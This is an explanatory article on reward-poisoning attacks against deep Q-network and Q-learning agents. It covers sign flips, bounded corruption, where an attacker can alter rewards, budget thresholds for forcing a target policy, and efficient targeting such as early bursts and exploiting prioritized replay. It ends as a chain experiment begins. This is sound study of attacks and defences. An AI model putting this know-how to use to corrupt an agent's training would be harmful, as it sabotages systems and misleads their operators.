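# Flipping and bounded corruption of rewards as attacks on deep Q-networks

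## How a deep Q-network learns from rewards and where an attacker can change them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent takes an action, its environment changes and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action in the long run. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method with a network that learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen.

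A DQN learns to tell good behaviour from bad only through rewards, so anyone who can alter them during training can alter what the agent learns. Researchers call this reward poisoning. Two of its simplest forms are the sign flip, which replaces a reward $r$ with $-r$, and bounded corruption, which adds or subtracts an amount up to some limit. A flip changes the reward by $2|r|$, so it also counts as bounded corruption when the limit is at least that large.

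Such access is plausible outside a simulator. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that users can give malicious ratings to robots and recommendation systems that learn from human feedback. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, imagine a self-driving car whose reward depends on its distance from the destination as measured by GPS. An attacker could falsify that reward by spoofing the GPS signal, without altering the car's software.

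### Values and the action gap

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

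$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The action gap is the difference between that value and the second-highest one.

Suppose an agent in state A can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait. Waiting gives no reward and leads to state B, where the only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the reward at A has a value of 1 and waiting has a value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the greedy policy is to wait, and the action gap is 0.8. If an attacker lowers the reward at B from 2 to 1.5, the value of waiting falls to 1.35 and the agent still waits. If the attacker lowers it to 1, the value of waiting falls to 0.9, so the agent takes the reward at A and loses 0.8 of true discounted return in every episode from then on.

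The attacker changed the decision in A by changing a reward in B, because the Bellman equation carries the change backwards, multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step. The size of the change mattered only relative to the gap between the actions' Q-values. A corruption that shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount does not change the greedy action, however large the shift.

### One update, step by step

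A DQN does not solve the Bellman equation outright. It nudges a network towards it, one small batch of experience at a time.

The agent picks an action by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise taking the action with the highest current value estimate from its network. The environment returns a reward and a next state. The agent writes the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ into the replay buffer, a large store of past experience, and then trains on a random batch of stored transitions. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps, which would otherwise destabilize training.

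For each transition in the batch the agent computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

or just $y = r$ if the episode ended there. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network in training and $\theta^-$ for those of the target network, an older copy that the agent holds fixed and refreshes from time to time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the replay buffer and the target network with stabilising the method. The difference $\delta = y - Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the training loss is its square. A gradient step then shifts the weights in proportion to $\delta$, so that the estimate moves up if the error is positive and down if it is negative.

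In the example, suppose the network's current estimate for waiting in A is 1.0 and the target network's value for B is 1.5. The true reward for waiting is 0, so the target is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, the error is $+0.35$, and the step raises the estimate. If an attacker subtracts 1 from that reward, the target is 0.35, the error is $-0.65$, and the step lowers the estimate. In general, adding $c$ to a reward adds $c$ to that transition's TD error, whatever the network's current weights.

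The squared-error loss draws the network towards the average of its targets, so if the same step sometimes carries its true reward and sometimes a false one, the estimate settles between the two, in proportion to how often each occurs. This dilutes the effect of a false reward, but the buffer prolongs it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes an Atari set-up in which the buffer holds the last million transitions and the agent trains on a batch of 32 for every 4 new ones, so each transition enters 8 updates on average. A single reward altered on arrival therefore distorts an average of eight gradient steps, spread over up to a million steps of play. Once the false transition has left the buffer, true rewards can start to undo the damage, provided the agent still visits the states concerned.

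### Four common modifications

Many of the agents in attack experiments are not plain DQNs, so it matters what the usual modifications do to a false reward.

Double DQN changes the second half of the target. A plain DQN takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their values are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, or 0.6 for four actions. The paper's remedy is to have the current network choose the next action and the target network evaluate it. The paper also proves that estimation errors from any source can cause the upward bias, which would include errors from random tampering that averages out to zero. Double DQN should help against that side effect,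 but it does nothing about the false reward itself, because $r$ enters both targets in the same way.

Dueling DQN leaves the learning rule alone and changes the network. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split it into one stream that estimates how good a state is, $V(s)$, and another that estimates how much each action adds, $A(s,a)$, and recombine them as

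$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

The network has separate streams because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. The action gap depends only on the second stream, since $V(s)$ is the same for all actions. A penalty on one action probably also lowers the shared $V(s)$, and with it the values of the other actions in that state. This would weaken the attack somewhat, but it is a guess based on the architecture, not a measured result.

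Prioritised replay is the modification that should worry a defender most. Instead of drawing transitions uniformly, the agent draws transition $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$, where the priority $p_i$ is the absolute TD error plus a small constant. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains the intuition that the agent should replay more often what it predicted badly, which often includes falsified rewards. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that Schaul and colleagues chose for this version, a transition with an error of 1 is drawn about four times as often as one with an error of 0.1. New transitions also enter at the highest priority so far, so a newly falsified reward tends to be replayed early. Schaul and colleagues shrink each update by a weight that offsets the oversampling, but the correction is only partial until the end of training. At their starting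 setting, the transition with the larger error still has about 2.3 times the influence per unit of error. They also warn that TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy, and offer a variant that ranks transitions by error and is therefore less sensitive to outliers.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. It is common in Atari experiments, where scores differ widely between games. An attacker who changes a reward before clipping can move the clipped value by at most 2. A flip keeps its full effect, while a large subtraction may have none. For example, if the reward is 10, the agent still receives 1 after an attacker subtracts 5, but it receives −1 after a flip. An attacker who writes directly into the replay buffer after clipping avoids this limit. Schaul and colleagues also clip TD errors, which limits how much one sampled transition can change the weights. Clipping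 rewards has a drawback even without an attacker, because the agent can no longer tell a reward of 100 from a reward of 1.

### Where the reward can change

An attacker can change a reward at three points along this path, and the same number of changes has a different effect at each.

Xu and colleagues put their attacker between the environment and the agent. The environment produces a reward $r$, the attacker adds a change, and the agent stores the sum in its replay buffer as if it were genuine. The attacker must choose each change immediately, knowing only what has happened so far, but the false reward can keep affecting training because the agent replays it from the buffer.

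An attacker who can access the buffer has more freedom, because they can wait, inspect everything stored, and change the old rewards that now matter most. Behzadan and Munir treat the agent's experience memory as a separate target, which anyone who finds a physical or software weakness could attack, and they distinguish modifying stored transitions from inserting invented ones.

Alternatively, the attacker can tamper with the batch after the agent has drawn it. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, flip rewards at this point, with access to the loss that the agent is about to minimise. An attacker here has more information than at any other point, but must also alter more rewards. If the attacker changes only the batch's copy, the buffer keeps the true reward and the next draw of the same transition is clean.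 With the Atari numbers, making 5% of the training data false takes one alteration per 20 steps of play if the attacker changes rewards on arrival, but eight if the attacker changes them in the batches, because the agent draws 160 transitions over the same 20 steps. Two experiments that each report corrupting "5% of rewards" may therefore involve quite different amounts of interference.

The agent's design can also prevent an attacker from using some of these positions. Xu and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on deep reinforcement learning because it requires the whole training batch before the attacker can choose any change. They object that this is impossible if the agent updates at every step and the attacker can no longer change earlier rewards.

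### What the attacker may do, know and want

Two limits on the attacker recur in the literature. The per-step bound $\Delta$ is the most the attacker may change any single reward; Xu and colleagues write it as $B$. The corruption budget $C$ is the number, or share, of training steps whose reward the attacker may change. If $c_t$ is the change at step $t$ of a training run of $T$ steps, then $|c_t| \le \Delta$ for every $t$, and $c_t$ is nonzero at most $C$ times. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues also cap the total change within an episode, because a defender might notice a large one. They test budgets between 0.5% and 20% of steps.

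They divide the difference between the best and worst possible episode returns by the maximum episode length and set the bound above the result, on the grounds that with a smaller bound, no attack may be able to influence learning. For CartPole, a pole-balancing task with rewards of 1, that threshold is just under 1. A bound of 1.5 would exceed it but still rule out flipping the reward's sign, which changes the reward by 2. The size of change needed to alter the greedy policy depends on the action gaps, and the five-state chain below gives exact figures.

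Within these limits, the attacker follows a corruption schedule, a rule that determines the times, states and actions at which to interfere. Some schedules are fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker instead needs some knowledge of what the agent has learned so far, and chooses the corruption accordingly.

A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and the network's weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but authors differ on what else the attacker may know or do. Under Xu and colleagues' strict definition, the attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works, and lacks the memory to learn from past observations. Behzadan and Munir also call their attack black-box, but their attacker knows the victim's reward function and trains a second DQN in the same environment to practise on. Their attack alters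 what the agent sees, not its rewards. Results under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

An attacker may want the agent to learn a policy with a low true return, meaning the uncorrupted reward that the policy earns, or may want it to learn one particular target policy. The second aim is harder because many policies are bad, but only the target policy or a close copy will meet it. Xu and colleagues pursue low return and state that their attacks do not cover target policies. They test the agent after every epoch of training and count the best policy it ever reached. This is a strict test of an attack, because an agent that learned the task early and then lost it under later corruption would count as undamaged.

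*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies. An attack on observations distorts what the agent perceives, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, and leaves the rewards unchanged. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern planted during training. The agent behaves normally until the pattern appears in its input.

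### Rewards in the standard test environments

Xu and colleagues ran double and dueling DQNs on four small control tasks common in this literature. The tasks' reward rules differ so much that the same attack can have different effects in each.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. By default, every step gives a reward of +1, including the one on which the pole falls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The current version also cuts the episode off at 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500. Because every reward is the same, the agent can learn which pushes are good only from how long the rewards continue. An optional setting gives 0 per step and −1 at the fall, so all the information is in one reward per episode,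 which would let an attacker with a small budget erase it.

MountainCar and Acrobot use negative rewards, unlike CartPole. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the flag at the top or the episode ends at 200 steps, so an agent that has never reached the flag has seen no reward other than −1. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm until its free end rises above a line. Each step gives −1, except that the step that reaches the line gives 0, and the limit is 500 steps. A high return means a short episode in these two tasks but a long one in CartPole, so flipping the sign of every reward favors longer episodes in MountainCar and Acrobot and shorter ones in CartPole.

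LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to set a craft down on a pad, has much more varied rewards. The reward for a step rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg in contact with the ground adds 10 points, while each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A crash earns −100 and a safe landing +100. In one version of the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, this final amount replaces the ordinary reward for that step, and in another it is added to it. That difference matters little to an attacker, but the range of reward sizes matters a great deal. Flipping the reward for a crash changes it by 200, while flipping the penalty for one main-engine frame on its own would change it by 0.6, so a per-step bound that permits the small flip may be far too tight for the large one.

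## What flipping the sign does to the best policy: CartPole and MountainCar

An attacker who flips the sign of every reward throughout training needs no knowledge of the task or the agent's progress. The outcome is also easy to predict, at least for an agent that learns perfectly.

### Flipping every reward

Take any fixed policy $\pi$. Flipping the rewards does not change how the environment responds to actions, so the policy still leads to the same states with the same probabilities. Its value is an average of discounted sums of rewards, and reversing every term reverses the total. With a tilde for quantities under corrupted rewards,

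$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}(-r_k)\Big] = -V^{\pi}(s)$$

The policy with the highest value under flipped rewards has the lowest value under the true rewards, as Xu and colleagues argue in an appendix. An agent that learns more effectively from the flipped rewards therefore ends up with a policy that does worse on the true ones.

After the flip, the agent may still take the originally best action in some states. In the earlier two-state example, the agent could take a reward of 1 in state A or wait for a reward of 2 in state B. Suppose B also offers a second action with a reward of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three possible plans are worth 1 (take the reward at A), 1.8 (wait, then take 2) and 0.45 (wait, then take 0.5). The flip turns these into −1, −1.8 and −0.45, so the agent waits and then takes 0.5. Only its choice in B has changed, so checking its behaviour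 in A alone would not reveal the attack.

In CartPole, the flip turns +1 per step into −1 per step, so the agent's best policy is to end the episode quickly. Suppose pushing the cart in one direction topples the pole after 10 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, toppling the pole this way has a true value of 9.6, while balancing it for all 500 steps has a true value of 99.3. Under flipped rewards the values are −9.6 and −99.3, so the agent learns to drop the pole at once.

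In MountainCar, the flip turns −1 per step into +1 per step, so the agent does best to avoid the flag until the episode runs out. It can easily do this by never accelerating, which keeps it in the valley. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* documentation, the car starts near the bottom of the valley with zero velocity, and one of its three actions is not to accelerate. Many other policies are equally bad, because any policy that fails to reach the flag has a true return of −200.

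In CartPole, the flip lowers the return from 500 to about 10. In MountainCar, Xu and colleagues estimate the return of a well-trained agent at about −100, and a successful flip lowers it to −200 by adding about 100 steps per episode. An agent that has not yet found the flag also scores −200, so a defender who looks only at the score cannot tell it from a poisoned agent. The flip may also make the flag harder to find. If the network's initial estimates are near zero, true rewards of −1 lower the values of actions the agent has tried, which makes untried actions look better. Flipped rewards of +1 raise those values, which makes untried actions look worse.

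Every step earns +1 in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar, so flipping the sign is the same as adding −2 to each reward in CartPole and +2 in MountainCar. Without discounting, a policy with expected episode length $L$ has a return of $L$ in CartPole, which becomes $(1+c)L$ when the attacker adds $c$ to every reward. Short episodes are therefore best when $c$ is below −1. Subtracting 1.5 from each reward would teach the agent the same policy as a flip, and a per-step limit of 1.5 would allow this but not a flip. In MountainCar the corrupted return is $(c-1)L$, so long episodes are best when $c$ is above 1.

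The constant matters only because the policy affects how long an episode lasts. If every CartPole episode ran for 500 steps, all policies would get the same extra amount and their ranking would not change. Xu and colleagues prove this for an attacker who adds a constant at random times. They also prove that such an attack achieves nothing if the constant favours policies that are already good, as a bonus per step does in CartPole.

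A full flip has to alter every nonzero reward, which in these two tasks means the reward at every step, and flips did little damage when Xu and colleagues allowed only a small budget. The attacker needs fewer changes when most rewards are zero. In the optional version of CartPole that gives 0 per step and −1 at the fall, the attacker need only flip the last reward of each episode. The agent then receives +1 for falling, and discounting makes an early fall worth more than a late one. In a 200-step episode, the attacker changes one reward in 200. Once the agent has learned to fall after 10 steps, the attacker changes one in 10 and so uses up the budget faster.

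### Flipping at random

Now suppose the attacker flips each reward independently with probability $p$, in all states and for all actions. The average reward the agent observes is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r$$

and by the same argument as before, every policy's value is multiplied by $1-2p$. If $p$ is below 0.5 the factor is positive, so all values shrink but their order stays the same, and the greedy policy does not change. At $p = 0.5$ every policy has an average value of zero and the rewards no longer contain any information about which one is better. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, and the best policy under corrupted rewards is the worst one under the true rewards, exactly as with a full flip. In CartPole with $p = 0.3$, the average reward per step is 0.4 and balancing is still best. With $p = 0.7$ it is −0.4 and falling is best.

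Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, study tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action instead of using a network. They prove that if rewards are corrupted at random with a fixed probability, as with random flips, the learned values converge to the solution of the Bellman equation with the average observed reward in place of the true one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold of 0.5 for GRPO, a policy-gradient method, when the checker that assigns rewards makes false positives and false negatives at equal rates.

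Below the threshold, the attacker can still slow the agent down. A flip leaves $r^2$ as it was, so the variance that random flips add to a fixed reward is

$$r^2 - (1-2p)^2 r^2 = 4p(1-p)\,r^2$$

For $r = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, the agent receives rewards with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84. The table gives the number of visits after which the standard error of the average reward falls to half of the mean. At that point the average is fairly strong evidence that the reward is positive.

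| Flip probability $p$ | Mean observed reward | Variance | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 96 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 396 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | about 1 | about 10,000 |

So flipping 49% of rewards does not change the policy that the agent would eventually learn, but the agent may well not learn it before training ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) derives a similar scaling for a tabular learner that is given the flip rates and corrects for them. The upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is 6.25 at $p = 0.3$ and 100 at $p = 0.45$.

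They also tested random flips on a DQN and a dueling DQN in CartPole, turning the usual reward of +1 into −1 with a fixed probability. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so the highest possible score was 200. Without any correction, the agents scored as follows.

| Flip probability | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.3 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

The theory predicts both the collapse at 0.7 and the way the agent fails. An agent that scores 11.8 is dropping the pole almost immediately. The moderate losses at 0.1 and 0.3 are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps, so the agents may have needed more training. Their agents also explored by a Boltzmann rule, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher Q-values. Flips shrink the differences between Q-values, which makes the agent's choices under this rule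 more random. Since the scores are averages over the last 30 episodes, some of the loss probably comes from this extra exploration rather than from a worse greedy policy.

The cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without learning Q-values, is less robust below the threshold. Its score fell from 98.1 at a flip probability of 0.1 to 28.8 at 0.3.

The threshold of 0.5 also depends on how much the attacker changes each reward. In CartPole, an attacker who subtracts $\Delta$ from a random share $\kappa$ of the rewards lowers the average reward per step by $\kappa\Delta$, and falling becomes the best policy once this reduction exceeds 1. A flip has $\Delta = 2$, so the attacker must flip more than half of the rewards. With $\Delta = 5$, the bound that Xu and colleagues set for CartPole, changing more than 20% of the rewards is enough.

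### Uneven flips

All of this assumes that every reward is equally likely to be flipped. An attacker who can choose which rewards to flip may need far fewer flips.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with immediate rewards of 1 and 0.6, and nothing follows. If the attacker flips both rewards with $p = 0.25$, the averages are 0.5 and 0.3 and the first action is still better. If the attacker flips only the first, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, and the agent switches to the second. In general, flipping only the better of two rewards $a > b$ reverses the choice when

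$$(1-2p)\,a < b, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{a-b}{2a}$$

which is 0.2 in this example. The closer the two rewards are, the fewer flips the attacker needs, but the less the agent loses by choosing wrongly.

The attack also requires fewer flipped rewards once it has worked. If the agent explores at random on 10% of steps, it takes the first action 95% of the time while it still prefers that action, and the attacker flips about 24% of all rewards. After the switch, the agent takes that action only 5% of the time, and the attacker flips about 1.25%.

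Targeting one action helps the attacker less when a good policy needs that action. A CartPole agent has to push left about half the time to keep the cart on the track. If the attacker flips only the rewards for left pushes, balancing still earns an average of $1-p$ per step. Pushing right until the pole falls avoids every flip, but is worth only 9.6 in the earlier example. It overtakes balancing only when $(1-p) \times 99.3$ drops below 9.6, which happens at a $p$ of about 0.9. A policy between these two might overtake balancing at a lower $p$, but the attacker would still need many more flips than in the two-action example.

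A sign flip also cannot increase a reward's magnitude. In an example by Maity and Mitra, one action in a certain state gives $d$, the other gives $-d$, and both lead to equally good futures. The attacker can corrupt rewards only in this state, with probability $\varepsilon$. Flipping only the better action's reward can at most produce a tie, and flipping both actions' rewards at the same rate reverses the choice only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Maity and Mitra instead let the attacker replace $d$ with $-C$ and $-d$ with $C$, where $C$ can be as large as necessary, so a small $\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the better action's average reward is $0.9d - 0.1C$ and the other's is the negative of that, so the choice reverses when $C$ exceeds $9d$.

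An attacker can also vary the flips over time. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling a wireless network, describes an attacker who inverts the reward's sign, or shrinks the reward, only when the agent is performing well. Good actions are more common in those periods, so the attacker flips their rewards more often than those of bad actions. The attacker can then flip fewer than half of all rewards but more than half of those for the best actions.

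### A burst of flips in the replay buffer

A DQN's replay buffer spreads a burst of flips at one point in training over a much longer period, so the burst isn't necessarily a mild version of the random flip.

If an attacker flips every reward for 10,000 consecutive steps while the agent samples uniformly from a full buffer of 100,000 transitions, the share of flipped transitions in the buffer rises steadily from 0 to 10%. It then stays at 10% for 90,000 steps, because new transitions first replace those stored before the attack. The agent overwrites the flipped transitions over the next 10,000 steps, and the last one disappears 100,000 steps after the attack ended. While the share is at 10%, a batch of 32 contains 3.2 flipped transitions on average, and about 97% of batches contain at least one.

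With one batch for every 4 steps, as in the Atari set-up, the agent draws transitions from the burst 80,000 times in all. A larger buffer would not change this total. In a buffer of a million transitions, flipped transitions would level off at 1% of the buffer instead of 10%, but the last one would stay for a million steps, or 250,000 gradient updates. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) also gives 250,000 updates as the age of the oldest policy in a buffer of that size.

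An early burst does more damage. If the attacker flips the first 10,000 rewards of training, the buffer at first contains only flipped transitions. They still make up half of it after 20,000 steps and fall to 10% only after 100,000. An agent that trains from the start would sample them about 268,000 times, more than three times as often as if the burst came when the buffer was full. It would also learn its first policy from reversed rewards, and so choose badly which states to explore.

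At the plateau, a burst that makes up 10% of the buffer may still change the greedy policy, although random flips with $p = 0.1$ would not. The flipped transitions all come from one stretch of play, when the agent had a particular policy and visited particular states. Suppose the buffer holds 400 transitions for some action in some state, and 300 of them date from the burst. The flip rate for this action is 75%, and a true reward of 1 averages −0.5. Another action in the same state might have hardly any flipped transitions. An attacker who flips every reward for a while therefore produces uneven flips without choosing any targets. The grid-world experiment described later varies both the rate and the timing of flips.

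### Assumptions that a DQN does not meet

Maity and Mitra's convergence result applies to a learner that receives a fresh sample for every state and action at every iteration, whereas a DQN samples only the states and actions it visits. If a run of flipped rewards makes an action look bad early on, the agent will rarely try it again, so the true rewards that would correct the estimate arrive slowly.

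The proof also requires step sizes $\alpha_t$ that shrink over time. Their sum must be infinite, so that the learner can recover from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise eventually averages out. A step size of $1/t$ satisfies both conditions. DQNs commonly use a fixed learning rate instead, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.001. With a fixed step size, the estimates never settle. When they are stored in a table, the variance of each estimate levels off at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the rewards. If the rewards of the earlier two actions, worth 1 and 0.6, are both flipped with $p = 0.3$, their averages differ by 0.16. If the learner updates both equally often with $\alpha = 0.1$, the difference between the two estimates fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the greedy action is wrong roughly a quarter of the time,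 however long training lasts. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it is wrong about 2% of the time. Training may therefore stop when the greedy action is wrong, even though the better action still has the higher average reward.

Another assumption is that the learner averages its targets, which is true of a squared-error loss but not of a DQN that clips its TD errors. Suppose the DQN limits each error to between −1 and 1, and the attacker flips a reward of 1 with probability $p < 0.5$. The flipped reward is more than 1 below the estimate, so it counts only as an error of −1. The upward and downward steps balance when the estimate $q$ satisfies $(1-p)(1-q) = p$, which gives

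$$q = \frac{1-2p}{1-p}$$

instead of $1-2p$. The estimate still reaches zero at $p = 0.5$, so the threshold for even flips is the same. Uneven flips become harder, though. In the two-action example, flipping the first reward with $p = 0.25$ now lowers its estimate only to 0.67, which is still above 0.6, and the attacker needs a $p$ of about 0.29 to reverse the choice.

The theory treats each Q-value as a separate entry in a table, but a network shares its weights among all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch also changes the network's outputs for states outside that batch. A flipped reward can therefore change the greedy action in a state where the attacker changed no rewards.

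These side effects are large even without an attack. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single gradient update with a batch of 32 changed a double DQN's greedy action in about 9% of states on average on Atari games. In Pong the figure was still around 5% late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing. Schaul and colleagues consider high-variance updates in deep networks the most likely cause. They also found that the greedy action changed in fewer states when they used a learning rule that widens the action gaps.

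Random flips worsen both factors by adding variance to the updates and multiplying every action gap by $1-2p$. A DQN under even flips at $p = 0.3$ might therefore have a less stable greedy policy than the tabular theory suggests, though Schaul and colleagues did not test corrupted rewards. This instability might not reduce return, since the Pong result shows that an agent can change its greedy action in many states without losing any.

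## How large a bounded change must be: Q-learning on a five-state chain

An attacker with a per-step bound $\Delta$ can change each reward by any amount up to $\Delta$. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved that a tabular Q-learning agent still learns its best policy if $\Delta$ is small enough, and that the attacker can impose a target policy if $\Delta$ is large enough.

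Their white-box attacker knows the environment and sees the agent's table of Q-values at every step. The target policy may cover only some states, since an attacker often cares about the agent's behaviour in only a few of them.

### How far the attacker can move a Q-value

When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the attacker adds $\delta$ to the reward, with $|\delta| \le \Delta$, the agent updates one entry of its table:

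$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The proof compares the attacked agent with two imaginary agents that start from the same table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives $r + \Delta$ and the other always receives $r - \Delta$. Suppose that before some update, no entry in the attacked agent's table is higher than the same entry in the $+\Delta$ agent's table. The update combines an old entry, a reward and a next-state value, using the same weights for both agents. None of these three is higher for the attacked agent, so its new entry cannot be higher either. By induction, the attacked agent's values never rise above the $+\Delta$ agent's, and by the same argument they never fall below the $-\Delta$ agent's.

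The imaginary agents receive consistent rewards, so the standard convergence theorem applies to them. An extra $\Delta$ at every step adds at most $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$ to any return. In the long run, therefore,

$$\big|\,Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses $\delta$, so the bound also covers adaptive attacks. It requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, with step sizes that shrink as described earlier.

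With $\gamma = 0.9$ an attacker can move a Q-value by up to $10\Delta$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ by up to $100\Delta$. In a task that never ends, the attacker reaches these limits by adding or subtracting $\Delta$ at every step, but this shifts all the Q-values by the same amount, so the agent's decisions don't change.

### The two thresholds

At worst, the best action in a state loses $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and its closest rival gains as much. The best action stays ahead if the action gap is larger than the sum of the two, so the agent eventually learns its best policy in every state if

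$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{(smallest action gap)}$$

An attacker with a particular target policy has to overcome the gap in every state where that policy differs from the best one. The largest of these gaps can therefore replace the smallest gap in the formula.

For the upper threshold, Zhang and colleagues construct an attack that works. They start from the true Q-values and write down the table that they want the agent to learn. In each target state it raises the values of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers those of the other actions by the same amount. The target action comes out on top if $2\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ exceeds the gap, which means

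$$\Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times \text{(largest gap to overcome)}$$

It remains to find rewards that would teach this table, which they call $Q'$. The Bellman equation gives them when solved for the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\big]$$

The attack changes the action's own value by at most $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and the discounted value of the next state by at most $\gamma\Delta/(1+\gamma)$. The new reward therefore differs from the true one by at most $\Delta$, so the attack stays within the bound. The agent then learns normally, but in a corrupted decision process whose best policy is the attacker's target.

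For a gap of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. Flipping a reward of 1 changes it by 2, which is 40 times the lower threshold and about twice the upper one. Under a per-step bound that permits such flips, an attacker can therefore impose any policy that requires overcoming gaps of up to about 2.1. An attacker who can only flip signs has less power, because they cannot choose the size of the change or raise a reward of 1.

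Between 0.05 and 0.95, the theorems do not determine the outcome. The change the attacker needs depends on how long the consequences of the two actions differ. Suppose the actions lead along separate paths that meet again after $n$ steps, with no other choices on the way. If the attacker lowers every reward on the better path by $\Delta$ and raises every reward on the other by the same amount, the gap between the two actions' values shrinks by $2\Delta(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attacker needs the following $\Delta$ to overcome a gap of 1:

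| Steps until the paths meet | Change needed per reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| never | 0.05 |

The lower threshold is thus exact when a decision's effects last forever, but ten times too low when they last only one step.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers should choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen the gaps, but this helps only if the attacker's bound stays the same. If the attacker can change each reward by a fixed proportion of its size, the bound also grows tenfold and the scaling adds no protection.

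### The chain experiment

The test environment is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Moving left in the leftmost state leaves the agent where it is. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move left in the leftmost state and right in all the others.

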